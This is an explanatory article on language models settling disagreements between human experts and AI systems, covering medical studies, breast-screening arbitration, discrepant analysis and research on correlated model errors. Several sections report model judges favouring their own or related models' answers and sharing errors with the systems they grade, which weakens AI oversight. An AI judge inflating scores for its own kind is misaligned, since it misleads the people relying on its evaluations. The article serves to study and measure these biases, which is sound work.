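# Using language models to settle disagreements between human experts and AI systems

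## What the adjudicator is asked to decide

Adjudication means that someone outside a disagreement settles it. In medicine, when two doctors read the same scan differently, a third has long been the one who often decides. AI systems now give diagnoses too, so a human expert may disagree with a machine. Researchers increasingly have a large language model, an AI system that reads and writes text like the one behind ChatGPT, settle these disagreements. The model may judge fairly, or it may favour answers written by other machines.

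A discordant case is one on which the expert and the AI system give different answers. The adjudicator is the person or model that decides between the two answers.

*Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor* (Hayat, Kudrautsau and colleagues, 2025) draws such cases from 500 consecutive online urgent-care visits in the United States. Each patient first chatted by text with Doctronic, an AI system that takes a medical history and writes a diagnosis and a plan, and then saw a clinician by video. For one patient, the clinician recorded a viral infection and Doctronic recorded viral pharyngitis, a sore throat caused by a virus. The researchers gave pairs of notes like these to OpenAI's language model GPT-4 and asked whether the main diagnoses matched. For this pair, GPT-4's answer was no.

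GPT-4 found no match in 97 pairs. A physician reviewed all 97 to decide who was right, which GPT-4 was not asked to do. The physician preferred the AI's note in 35 and the clinician's in 9, and could not decide in 17 (between contact dermatitis and mild cellulitis, for example). In the other 36, including the sore throat case, the AI and the clinician did not disagree; the clinician had just written the diagnosis less specifically.

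It is hard to know from the 35 to 9 result in the AI's favor whether the AI was really better. The clinicians had a copy of Doctronic's note before they saw the patient, so the two answers were not independent. The researchers could not hide from the physician which note was which, because the AI's notes were so uniform that the physician could recognize them within a few pairs. All the authors belong to Doctronic's research group. The physician also compared the notes without knowing what the patients turned out to have.

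If a language model also takes over the physician's step, a machine decides whether the human or another machine was right. *Reverse Physician-AI Relationship* (2025) describes a similar setup. A diagnostic model, DxDirector-7B, and specialists at a Chinese hospital diagnosed the same patients. An evaluation agent running on GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 then scored how well the model's diagnoses aligned with the specialists' and judged whether the model could replace the specialists. Because the specialists' diagnoses were the standard, the model would presumably have scored lower where it was right and a specialist was wrong. The result therefore depends heavily on the exact question the adjudicator is given.

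### How a model judge works

A model judge is a language model used to score, rank or choose between answers, a practice known in the research literature as LLM-as-a-judge. Researchers use it mostly because human grading is slow. Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* that grading long written answers takes a lot of expensive physician time.

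The judge is usually an ordinary chat model instructed to act as a judge by its prompt (the text it receives). The prompt contains the question or case notes, one or more candidate answers, the criteria, and the required format of the reply. The model often replies with some reasoning followed by a number or a choice, which is taken as the judgment.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives typical prompts for a model acting as judge. In one, the model acts as an expert evaluator, analyses a single answer step by step, then rates it from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. In another, it compares two answers, labelled A and B, and picks the better one based on helpfulness, accuracy and depth of explanation. The judge can also rate an answer against a reference answer, which helps on factual questions it may be unable to answer correctly itself. Clarity and depth of explanation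 have little to do with whether a diagnosis is correct, so a doctor who gives a correct diagnosis in three words could lose on both.

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews 134 studies that used model judges on medical tasks. Nearly all of them guided the judge through the wording of its prompt, though some also retrained the model or combined several judges. When researchers compared the judges with human experts, agreement was often moderate to strong but varied a lot from task to task. The review also lists known faults: a judge may prefer whichever answer comes first, the longer answer, fluent writing over sound reasoning, or the output of a related model. The usual remedies are to shuffle the order of the answers, hide who wrote them, control their length, and repeat the judgment.

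Even the layout of the prompt can affect the scores. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) found that when a prompt lists the possible scores, models tend to choose scores at particular positions in the list. Changing the order of the criteria also changed the scores. For most models, a few random reorderings reduced the error.

Judges also differ in how harshly they grade. Buckley and colleagues had three leading models use the same scoring guide to grade the same answers to a set of diagnostic cases. Gemini gave an average of 74%, the same as the physicians' average, while GPT-5 gave 59% and Claude 57%. On other tasks the order changed, and Claude went from the harshest of the three to the most lenient. A harsh judge can still be impartial, because marking down the expert and the AI equally doesn't change which side wins.

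### Conflicting verdicts and conflicting texts

An expert and an AI system can disagree in two ways. They may pick conflicting verdicts from a few fixed options, for example when deciding whether to call a patient back or whether to include a study in a review. Or they may give conflicting written answers, which usually also differ in length, wording and detail.

Style can sway an adjudicator only when the verdict comes with a written explanation. If the adjudicator sees only the verdict, an AI's "recall" looks exactly like a radiologist's.

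Style can easily affect how texts are scored, as the peer-review file of *Towards Autonomous Medical Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) shows. The study compared MIRA, an AI agent running on GPT-4o, with physicians on simulated emergency visits built from real hospital records. One measure counted how many of a patient's regular medicines the agent or the physician prescribed on admission. MIRA wrote out every drug. Some physicians wrote "continue home meds", normal emergency department shorthand, which was counted as no matches. MIRA scored 94.6% and the physicians 5.1%. A referee objected that this measured compliance with a prompt rather than clinical competence. The researchers answered that they had asked the physicians to prescribe the actual drugs, but they changed the measure to give the shorthand full credit and report that MIRA still did better.

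Reducing each text to a verdict, such as a diagnosis from a standard list, helps remove differences in style. But a person or model has to do the reducing, and GPT-4 made a mistake at this step when it counted a viral infection and viral pharyngitis as different diagnoses.

Shared errors are a problem for both verdicts and texts. An error is shared when two parties make the same mistake on the same case more often than chance would produce. If an unusual case misleads both the AI system and the adjudicator, the adjudicator will confirm the AI's mistake however the answers are presented, so a third opinion is worth less than it seems. Judges from different companies can also share errors. Rouillard, Mundia and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Accurately Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical Reasoning?*, used a jury of three models, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, to score diagnoses for South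 African hospital patients. In eight cases, at least one model rated a diagnosis as far safer than an expert panel had, and in five of those, at least two models did. Eight cases is a very small sample, but this much overlap would be surprising if the models had erred independently.

### Four things that "favouring the AI" can mean

Suppose that a model judge sides with the AI system in most discordant cases. It is natural to say that the judge favours the AI, but this could mean any of the following:

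- Self-preference: the judge rates its own model's answer above what the answer merits, as when GPT-4o grades GPT-4o.
- Family preference: the judge does the same for related models, such as those of one developer.
- Machine-text preference: the judge favours text written by any model over text written by people, at equal quality.
- The AI was right, and the judge chose correctly.

A study's design often cannot separate self-preference, family preference and machine-text preference. In the MIRA study, evaluators running on GPT-4o compared MIRA, an agent also running on GPT-4o, with human physicians. All three preferences would have raised MIRA's scores, and so would better work by MIRA. The referee called this risk "style-matching bias" and suggested using a judge from another company. That would address self-preference and family preference, but not a general preference for machine-written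 text. The researchers instead had a physician re-check every step that used a model judge. The physician mostly agreed with the judges, and the remaining errors favoured neither side. This is decent evidence that the judges were fair in that study, to the extent that the physician's reading can be trusted.

Rouillard and colleagues tested separately for self-preference and family preference and found neither. Buckley and colleagues found no systematic self-preference on the four clinical tasks where they tested for it. But Rouillard and colleagues compared a judge's scores for its own model, or its own developer's models, with its scores for other models. A judge could show no bias in that comparison and still favor every model over a doctor. Rouillard and colleagues' jury also saw the expert panel's diagnosis, which probably leaves less room for the judges' own preferences than an open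 question about which answer is better.

Counting how often the judge sides with the AI does not settle whether the AI or the expert is right more often, because the judge can be wrong. If a judge sides with the AI in 70 of 100 disagreements in which exactly one party is right, the AI may still have been right in fewer than half of them.

Suppose a judge sides with the AI in 70 of 100 disagreements and with the expert in the other 30. If the AI was right in those 70 and wrong in the other 30, the judge made no mistakes. If the AI was right in only 50, all of them among the 70, the judge wrongly overruled the expert 20 times. The AI might also have been right in 70 cases, but not the same 70. For example, the judge might have backed a wrong AI ten times and a wrong expert ten times. The judge would then have sided with the AI the correct number of times, even though one in five of its decisions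 was wrong.

The judge's record is 70 to 30 in all of these situations, so telling them apart requires knowing who was right in each case. That knowledge has to come from outside the dispute, from a reference standard, which is the best available determination of the right answer, such as a biopsy or years of follow-up. Even the definition of machine-text preference depends on a reference standard, because it includes the condition "at equal quality" and someone has to establish the quality first.

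Many studies use a panel of experts as the reference standard. This is reasonable when nothing better exists, but panels make mistakes. When Rouillard and colleagues had new panels re-score a sample of diagnoses on a five-point scale, the new scores matched the original ones exactly only 30% to 37% of the time. In one case, the original panel marked a diagnosis as dangerous for leaving out tuberculosis, although the diagnosis included it. A judge that disagreed with the panel there was right, but its answer still counts as an error under the study's method.

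Even a good reference standard can show that a judge wrongly sided with the AI, but not why. Self-preference and a shared error are counted as the same kind of mistake, so to separate them researchers have to change who wrote the answers or which model judges them.

### Why breast screening is informative

Breast screening is a useful example because the right answer often becomes known later. Screening programmes take mammograms (breast X-rays) of women without symptoms. In double reading, two readers interpret the same mammogram, and each decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. If they disagree, the case goes to arbitration, where a third reader or a panel decides. A European Commission guideline document distinguishes arbitration from consensus, in which the two readers discuss the case themselves. According to *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer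 screening*, two readers and an arbiter are the European standard, while a single reader is the norm in the United States.

The AI systems that read mammograms are image classifiers that rate how suspicious a scan looks and flag it above some threshold. They do not write answers, and the arbiters are people. Screening records can therefore show how people settle conflicting verdicts when one of the readers is a machine, but not whether a language model would favor machine-written prose.

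Arbitration decides many cases. *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (2018) covers 805,206 women at English centres that used only human readers. The first reader alone recalled 4.76% of the women, and at least one of the two readers recalled 6.19%. After arbitration, 4.08% were recalled, so about 17,000 women whom a reader had wanted to recall were not.

Adjudication works only if the readers disagree openly. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* reports that second readers who could see the first reader's decision seemed to copy some of the decisions to recall women. Those cases never reached arbitration, and more healthy women came back for tests. The clinicians who had Doctronic's notes before their visits were in a similar position, so some disagreements may have been lost there too.

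The reference standard comes from what happens next. Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers*, counted a woman as having cancer if doctors found it at the current screen, before the next one, or at the next one, normally three years later. For 86,287 women at their first screen, the first reader's decisions compare with the eventual diagnoses as follows:

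| First reader's decision | Cancer | No cancer found |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 738 | 7,517 |
| No recall | 541 | 77,491 |
| Total | 1,279 | 85,008 |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the reader flags, here 738 out of 1,279, or 57.7%. Specificity is the share of healthy cases that the reader leaves unflagged, here 77,491 out of 85,008, or 91.2%.

The poor sensitivity may partly reflect cancers that were too small to see, or absent, at the first screen, since 387 of the 1,279 were found only at the next one. Follow-up may also have missed some cancers. There were no next-screen data for 4,641 women, who were counted as not having cancer because none had been found.

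An arbiter sees only the discordant cases, and cancer can be rare among them. In Quinn and colleagues' study, the two readers disagreed about 5,542 women at their first screen, of whom 131 had cancer. An arbiter who refused every recall would have been right about 98% of the time but would have sent all 131 women with cancer home. Accuracy alone is therefore a poor measure of an arbiter's performance. The failure would be clear from this arbiter's sensitivity, the proportion of women with cancer who were recalled, which would be zero.

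## What probability theory says about a third opinion

A third opinion is most useful when the third party makes different mistakes from the first two. A made-up example shows how much less useful an adjudicator is when it tends to repeat the AI's answer, and how misleading the results become if researchers then treat its decisions as the truth.

### A worked example

Suppose an expert and an AI system answer the same yes/no question about many patients, such as whether a scan shows cancer. Each is right 85% of the time. Their mistakes are independent, meaning that the AI is no more likely to be wrong on the cases the expert gets wrong than on any others. Multiplying the probabilities gives four groups of cases:

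- Both are right: 0.85 × 0.85 = 72.25%.
- Only the expert is right: 0.85 × 0.15 = 12.75%.
- Only the AI is right: 0.15 × 0.85 = 12.75%.
- Both are wrong: 0.15 × 0.15 = 2.25%.

The expert and the AI therefore disagree on 25.5% of cases, and each is right in half of those. Because there are only two possible answers, they agree whenever both are wrong. This happens in 2.25% of cases, which never reach the adjudicator, so even a perfect adjudicator could raise the final accuracy only to 97.75%.

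The final accuracy is the 72.25% of questions that the expert and the AI both answer correctly, plus the disputes that the adjudicator decides correctly. An independent adjudicator who is right 90% of the time adds 0.9 × 25.5%, or 22.95%, for a total of 95.2%. That is about ten points better than the expert or the AI alone, and five points better than the adjudicator alone.

Now suppose the adjudicator repeats the AI's answer in half of the disputes and judges the other half independently, with the same 90% accuracy. The AI is right in half of the disputes, so repeating its answer is right half the time. The adjudicator is then right in 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 90% = 70% of disputes, and the final accuracy is 72.25% + 0.7 × 25.5% = 90.1%, which removes half the benefit of the third opinion.

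The AI wins every dispute in which the adjudicator repeats the AI's answer. It also wins half of the others, because an independent adjudicator sides with the AI in 90% of the disputes where the AI is right and 10% of those where the expert is right. Altogether, the AI wins 75% of disputes. The adjudicator's mistakes mostly favor the AI. The adjudicator sides with the AI in 55% of the disputes where the expert is right, but with the expert in only 5% of those where the AI is right. The difference between these two error rates, here 50 percentage points, is the adjudicator's error gap.

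An adjudicator who always repeats the AI is right in half of the disputes. The final accuracy is 72.25% + 12.75% = 85%, the same as the AI's alone, so the expert's opinion does not improve accuracy.

Final accuracy alone is not enough to tell whether an adjudicator is partial. Disputed cases are probably harder than average, and an impartial adjudicator who got only 70% of them right would also reach a final accuracy of 90.1%. But that adjudicator would side with the AI in half of the disputes instead of three-quarters.

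### Treating the settled answers as the truth

Grading both parties against the settled answers, for lack of a reference standard, can make two equally accurate parties look unequal. In the half-repeating case, the expert and the AI are each right 85% of the time. The AI matches the settled answer on the 74.5% of cases where the two agreed and on 75% of the remaining 25.5%, so it appears to be 93.6% accurate. The expert matches it on the same 74.5% but on only a quarter of the disputes, and so appears to be 80.9% accurate.

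| Adjudicator | Disputes decided correctly | Disputes the AI wins | Final accuracy | AI's apparent accuracy | Expert's apparent accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 50% | 50% | 85.0% | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| Independent, 90% accurate | 90% | 50% | 95.2% | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| Repeats the AI half the time | 70% | 75% | 90.1% | 93.6% | 80.9% |
| Always repeats the AI | 50% | 100% | 85.0% | 100% | 74.5% |

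The expert and the AI each get the same score whether a coin or a good independent adjudicator settles their disagreements, so these scores can't be used to tell whether the adjudicator is any good. Both scores are also 2.25 percentage points too high, because in the 2.25% of cases where the expert and the AI are both wrong, their shared answer is accepted as settled and both are marked correct.

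To find those cases, someone has to check answers that nobody disputed. In this example, about 3% of the agreed answers are wrong. A random sample of 100 would contain about three mistakes on average, and roughly one sample in twenty would contain none.

### The dispute over discrepant analysis

Medical statisticians argued about this problem in the 1990s. Laboratories were adopting tests that detect an infection by copying the microbe's DNA, and they had to evaluate these against older tests that could miss infections the new ones found. They often used a method called discrepant analysis, in which the laboratory runs both the new test and a comparison test on every specimen, then a confirmatory test only where the two disagree (Lipman and Astles, 1998, *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis*). *The Discrepancy in Discrepant Analysis* (Hadgu, 1996) challenged the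 method and its use in evaluating DNA tests for chlamydia.

*Evaluation of Bias in Diagnostic-Test Sensitivity and Specificity Estimates* (1998) gives a sensible reason for using discrepant analysis. If the new test is more sensitive than the old one, many infected people will be positive on the new test and negative on the old. Researchers who treat the old test as the truth will count each of these correct results as a false positive. Discrepant analysis retests those specimens so that the new test's correct results can be counted as correct.

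Suppose 100 people in 1,000 are infected, a new test detects 90% of infections and an old one 70%, their misses are independent, and neither gives false alarms. Both tests detect 63 of the infected people, only the new test detects 27, only the old test detects 7, and both miss 3. Judged against the old test, 27 of the new test's 90 positive results look like false alarms, so its specificity appears to be 97.1% when it is 100%. A reliable confirmatory test corrects this error completely.

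But the correction makes the new test's sensitivity look too high. The laboratory now counts 97 infected people instead of 100, because nobody retested the 3 whom both tests missed. The new test appears to detect 90 of 97, or 92.8%, instead of 90%.

In general, let s be the new test's sensitivity and r the old test's. With no false alarms, independent misses and a perfect confirmatory test, discrepant analysis gives

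apparent sensitivity = s / (s + (1 − s)r).

The denominator should cover all infected people and equal 1, but it leaves out those whom both tests miss, a share of (1 − s)(1 − r). The estimate is therefore too high unless one of the tests never misses an infection.

In this example, the method removes an error of 2.9 points in specificity and introduces one of 2.8 points in sensitivity. This trade is defensible, particularly for a rare infection, where a small error in specificity can make it look as if most of a good test's positive results are false alarms. But the trade depends on the tests missing different people. If the old test missed the same 10 people as the new test, the two would agree on all of them, so those misses would stay hidden and the new test would appear to detect every infection.

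The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical tests in the United States, came down against the practice. The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) works through an example with 220 patients, in which a reference standard shows who really has the condition:

| New test | Old test | Patients | Patients who have the condition |
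|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 40 | 39 |
| Positive | Negative | 5 | 5 |
| Negative | Positive | 4 | 1 |
| Negative | Negative | 171 | 6 |

The tests agree on 211 patients, or 95.9%. In the 9 disagreements, the new test is right 8 times. Investigators using discrepant analysis would change the old test's result in those 8 cases, which would raise the apparent agreement to 219 of 220, or 99.5%. The new test's sensitivity, calculated from the revised results, would be 45 out of 46, or 97.8%, but its true sensitivity is 44 out of 51, or 86.3%.

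Most of that difference comes from the 6 patients with the condition whom both tests missed. If the misses had been independent, there would have been only one or two such patients.

Retesting can turn disagreements into agreements but not the reverse, because nobody retests the patients on whom the tests agree. The FDA points out that even a coin flip would therefore improve the apparent agreement. With 9 disputes to settle, coin flips would raise it from 95.9% to about 98% on average.

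The FDA holds that a valid estimate requires a reference standard and checking at least some of the cases where the two tests agree. Checking only the disagreements against a reference standard can show which test is right more often, but not by how much. The same limit applies to Doctronic's 35 to 9 result, which cannot show how accurate either party was even if the physician was right every time.

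Some statisticians have proposed modified versions of discrepant analysis, but a systematic review, *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, reports that the basic method is typically not recommended. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* (2026) is an example of careful current practice. The researchers ran a third test on 86 discordant results, and it matched the new test in 55 and the older one in 31. They reported these counts but did not change any results, partly because the third test was another molecular test with its own design and sensitivity.

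Researchers have nevertheless applied a version of discrepant analysis to language models. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) examines how well GPT and Gemini detect hallucinations, meaning statements that a source text does not support. Two people re-examined cases where either model's answer conflicted with the dataset's original label. On one dataset they reviewed all 41 conflicts, and the new labels raised Gemini's measured accuracy from 87.7% to 96.2% and GPT's from 86.0% to 90.2%.

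Some of that increase is probably real, since human labels contain mistakes. But the researchers assumed the original label was correct whenever both models agreed with it, so any mistake that all three shared still counts in the models' favour. Reviewers of the conflicts also chose "hallucination" 83% of the time, and Gemini had reported many more hallucinations than GPT, which may be why Gemini gained more.

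*JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) treats the same kind of data more carefully. It compares two model judges, JEV and GPT-6, and uses people to settle their disagreements. On one benchmark, people sided with GPT-6 in 57 of 69 disagreements and with JEV in one. The paper corrects the labels on the disputed items but presents the resulting accuracy only as a sensitivity analysis, a check on how much the conclusions depend on the labels.

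### How often language models share errors

The more often a real model judge makes the same mistakes as the AI system it judges, the further it falls short of the independent adjudicator in the worked example. Several studies have measured how often pairs and groups of models make the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examines multiple-choice questions, where two models can both be wrong and still disagree. It uses existing records of 71 models answering 14,042 questions and 349 models answering 12,032. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time in the first set, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. In the second set, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company chose the same wrong answer somewhat more often, as did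 pairs of more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

Kim and colleagues also used one model as a judge, grading other models against its answers. The judge marked wrong answers as correct when they matched its own, so it overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from its own company. It understated the accuracy of stronger models because it marked their correct answers wrong wherever its own were wrong. A model judge therefore doesn't automatically favour an AI system, and it can underrate one that is more accurate than itself.

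Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether judges give higher scores to models that resemble them. Their measure of similarity starts from the agreement that chance would produce:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The expert and the AI in the worked example would agree on 74.5% of cases by chance, because each is right 85% of the time. If they agreed on 80%, their similarity would be 5.5 / 25.5, or about 0.22. The full version of the measure also counts different wrong answers as disagreement and uses the probability each model gives to each answer.

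The researchers gave 39 models 8,707 difficult questions in two forms. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to each of nine judges. The judges then marked the models' free-text answers right or wrong without seeing the correct answers. Judges gave higher scores to models that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, which also raises scores, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65.

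In one case, a large Qwen model from Alibaba marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version, the small Qwen model scored only 41% and the Llama model 51%. Goel and colleagues say their results show correlation, not causation, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to a judge without also changing its ability.

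They also compared 130 models and found that mistakes become more alike as models become more capable. This does not mean that better models are wrong together more often. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula that separates the two effects. If two parties have error rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors (0 if independent, 1 if they err on exactly the same cases), then

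probability that both are wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

More accurate models can share fewer errors overall and still be worse at catching each other's errors. Suppose two models are each wrong on 15% of cases, with a correlation of 0.3 between their errors. They are both wrong on 6.1% of cases, so when one is wrong, the other is also wrong about 40% of the time. If two better models are each wrong on 5% of cases, with a correlation of 0.5, they are both wrong on only 2.6% of cases, but when one is wrong, the other is also wrong more than half the time.

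Measured correlations between model judges' errors are about this large. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven developers on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen. On the main dataset of 1,000 items, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one.

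Kohli converts this correlation into a number of independent votes, using a standard formula from survey statistics. For k judges with an average correlation φ,

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

With k = 9 and φ = 0.39, the nine judges are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. When they were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, against 71.8% for the best single judge. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more correlated. By the same measure, human panels were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges across three datasets, and the model panels to 2.2 to 2.5. This comparison probably favors the human panels, because Kohli simulated them by drawing votes from the pooled human answers, and the majority human answer was defined as correct.

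A correlation of 0.39 has a large effect on the worked example. The adjudicator is still wrong 10% of the time and the AI 15%, but their errors now have this correlation, while the expert's errors stay independent of both. By the formula, the adjudicator and the AI are both wrong on 5.7% of cases. The adjudicator makes the same mistake 38% of the time when the AI is wrong, but is wrong only 5% of the time when the AI is right.

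The adjudicator therefore sides with the AI in 66% of disputes, and final accuracy falls from 95.2% to 92.3%. If researchers treat the adjudicator's decisions as correct, the AI appears to be 91.4% accurate and the expert 83.1%.

This adjudicator has no preference for the AI, but its decisions favor the AI because it shares more errors with the AI than with the expert. If it shared errors equally with both, the final accuracy could still suffer, but neither side would gain. The published correlations compare models with other models, so they do not show how large the difference in shared errors is when one party is a human expert. A language model plausibly shares more errors with another language model than with a doctor, but this needs to be measured on the same cases.

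Choosing a judge from another company, as the MIRA study's referee suggested, seems to reduce shared errors only a little. In Kohli's panel, each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different developers, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude and Gemini. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models from five families on true and false claims, mostly by training simple classifiers, called probes, to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Much of the overlap came from each model's own error rate, so an accurate judge may be a better choice than one picked only for being from another family.

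The limit that kept the perfect adjudicator from exceeding 97.75% also applies when more models are added. Chen (2026) states the general rule in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*: if a system must choose one of its models' answers, its accuracy cannot exceed 100% minus the share of questions that every model gets wrong. Chen measured that share for 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 models were wrong on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2%. Because there were so few of these failures, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 3.0% to 8.1%.

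The correlations between pairs of models would have predicted only about 2.3%. Chen proves that pairwise correlations cannot determine how often a whole group fails together, so checking judges two at a time can make a panel look safer than it is. The question format also matters. When Chen gave models graduate-level science questions without the multiple-choice options, all the models failed on the same 12.7% of them. Five models graded the answers, so that figure may include grading errors. Still, writing a diagnosis is more like answering an open-ended question than picking from a list.

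Some apparent shared errors are really mistakes in the answer key, since accurate models will all "fail" a question whose official answer is wrong. Such mistakes cannot explain all shared errors, because Gorbett and colleagues found a correlation of 0.28 between the errors in models' direct yes/no answers on a set of simple factual statements with very few labelling mistakes.

They also describe a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Each model judges a claim and its opposite separately, for example that sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two and that it is larger. Exactly one of these is true, so if two models accept both, they must share an error. Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. If they also both accept the true claim in 6 of those 10, the check exposes 6 shared errors. In the other 4, nothing contradicts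 the shared wrong answer, so only a reference standard can expose it.

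## Experiments on judges that score their own model's answers

A judge that shares errors with an AI system can favour that system's answers without preferring its own work. To measure self-preference, researchers also have to rule out the possibilities that the judge's own answer was better, or that the judge could not tell which answer was better and guessed. The earliest experiments did not fully rule out either possibility.

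### Recognition and familiarity

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had language models judge summaries of news articles. The models favoured their own summaries, and the better a model was at recognising its own summaries, the more it favoured them. One interpretation was that the models favoured these summaries because they recognised them as their own.

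Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a simpler explanation. They measured self-preference in eight models and found it especially high in GPT-4. They then looked at perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. The model reads the text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and gives a probability to the token that actually comes next:

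perplexity = exp(−average log-probability per token).

The more predictable a text is to a model, the lower its perplexity. If the model gave every token a probability of one in four, the perplexity would be 4. A model's own writing is usually predictable to it, because it writes by choosing tokens to which it assigns a high probability. Wataoka and colleagues found that judges rated low-perplexity texts higher than human raters did, whether or not the judge had written them. A judge may therefore favour its own answers because they are predictable to it, even if it does not recognise them as its own.

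### Is the judge's own answer better?

A judge that often prefers its own answers may just write better ones. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, met this objection with questions that have checkable answers, in mathematics, general knowledge and programming. Eleven judges from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families compared their own answers with those of seven other models. The researchers then looked at the comparisons in which exactly one answer was right, and calculated two figures:

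legitimate share = votes for its own correct answer / all votes for its own answer

harmful rate = votes for its own wrong answer / all cases in which its own answer was wrong.

On mathematics, the largest Qwen model had a legitimate share of about 97% and a harmful rate of 86%. Both can be high because they have different denominators. A judge that always votes for itself and happens to be right in 96 of 100 comparisons has a legitimate share of 96% and a harmful rate of 100%. A high legitimate share is therefore good evidence that the model writes good answers, but poor evidence that it judges well. The harmful rate matters more for adjudication because it covers the cases in which the other party was right.

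Most questions put to a model judge have no answer key, so *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses three outside models as "gold" judges: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. It measures a judge's bias as the share of comparisons the judge awards to its own answers minus the share the gold judges award them. In one pairing, Qwen2.5-72B gave itself 52.3% of the wins against a Llama model of similar size, while the Llama model gave Qwen 50.0% and the gold judges gave it 54.5%. By this measure Qwen underrated its own answers, although a comparison with the Llama model's verdicts alone would have suggested a slight bias in its own favor.

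The two studies seem to disagree about large models, but a model can have less bias overall and still be more likely to choose its own answer when that answer is wrong, because strong models give fewer wrong answers. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that stronger models were more likely to prefer their own wrong answers. Chen, Wang and colleagues found less bias in larger models, with 41.7 points for the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 2.1 for one nearly thirty times its size. If a large model's answer is worse in 5% of comparisons and it chooses its own answer in 86% of those, its score is inflated by 4.3 points. If a small model's answer is worse in 60% of comparisons and it chooses its own answer in half of those, its score is inflated by 30 points.

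The gold judges are themselves language models, which is a weakness. They agreed with human annotators on 74% of a sample, and with each other on about 84% of the answers from one pair of models. Some of the extra agreement between the judges may come from errors they share.

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used people as the standard. Nine models answered 596 prompts, and three trained raters scored each answer on criteria such as correctness and helpfulness. The same nine models then scored the answers too. The researchers fitted a regression that, leaving aside a term for each criterion, amounts to

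judge's score = judge's usual level + b × human score + self-bias + family bias + error.

The self-bias term applies only when the judge wrote the answer, and the family term only when a related model did. The other terms account for judges that are strict with every model or follow the human scores only loosely. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their own answers higher scores than the human ratings warranted, and GPT and Claude judges did the same for related models. Llama 3 8B gave its own answers lower scores than the human ratings warranted. The effects were small, around 0.02 on a scale with a maximum of 1, but the gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was about that size. Noise in the human ratings could inflate the estimates, because any difference in quality that the raters missed would count as bias.

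### Swapping in another model's wrong answer

Even with a perfect answer key, guessing can produce a high harmful rate in a judge that has no self-preference. A judge that got a question wrong may be unable to tell a right answer from a wrong one. If it guesses between the two, it will choose its own wrong answer half the time, for a harmful rate of 50%.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, designed a control for this. It works as follows:

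1. Take a question on which the judge's own answer was worse than a reference model's answer.
2. Ask the judge to choose between the two, and record the probability that it picks its own.
3. Find a stand-in, another model whose answer to that question was also worse than the reference model's.
4. Ask the judge to choose between the stand-in's answer and the reference model's, and record the probability that it picks the stand-in's.
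5. Subtract the stand-in's probability from the judge's own, and average the result over all such questions.

In symbols, with s(A, B) for the probability that the judge picks answer A over answer B,

self-preference = average of [s(own answer, reference answer) − s(stand-in answer, reference answer)].

Suppose the right answer is 12, the judge wrote 15 and the stand-in wrote 9. If the judge picks 15 over 12 with 55% probability, it looks badly biased toward its own answer. But if it also picks 9 over 12 with 50% probability, authorship can explain only the difference of 5 percentage points.

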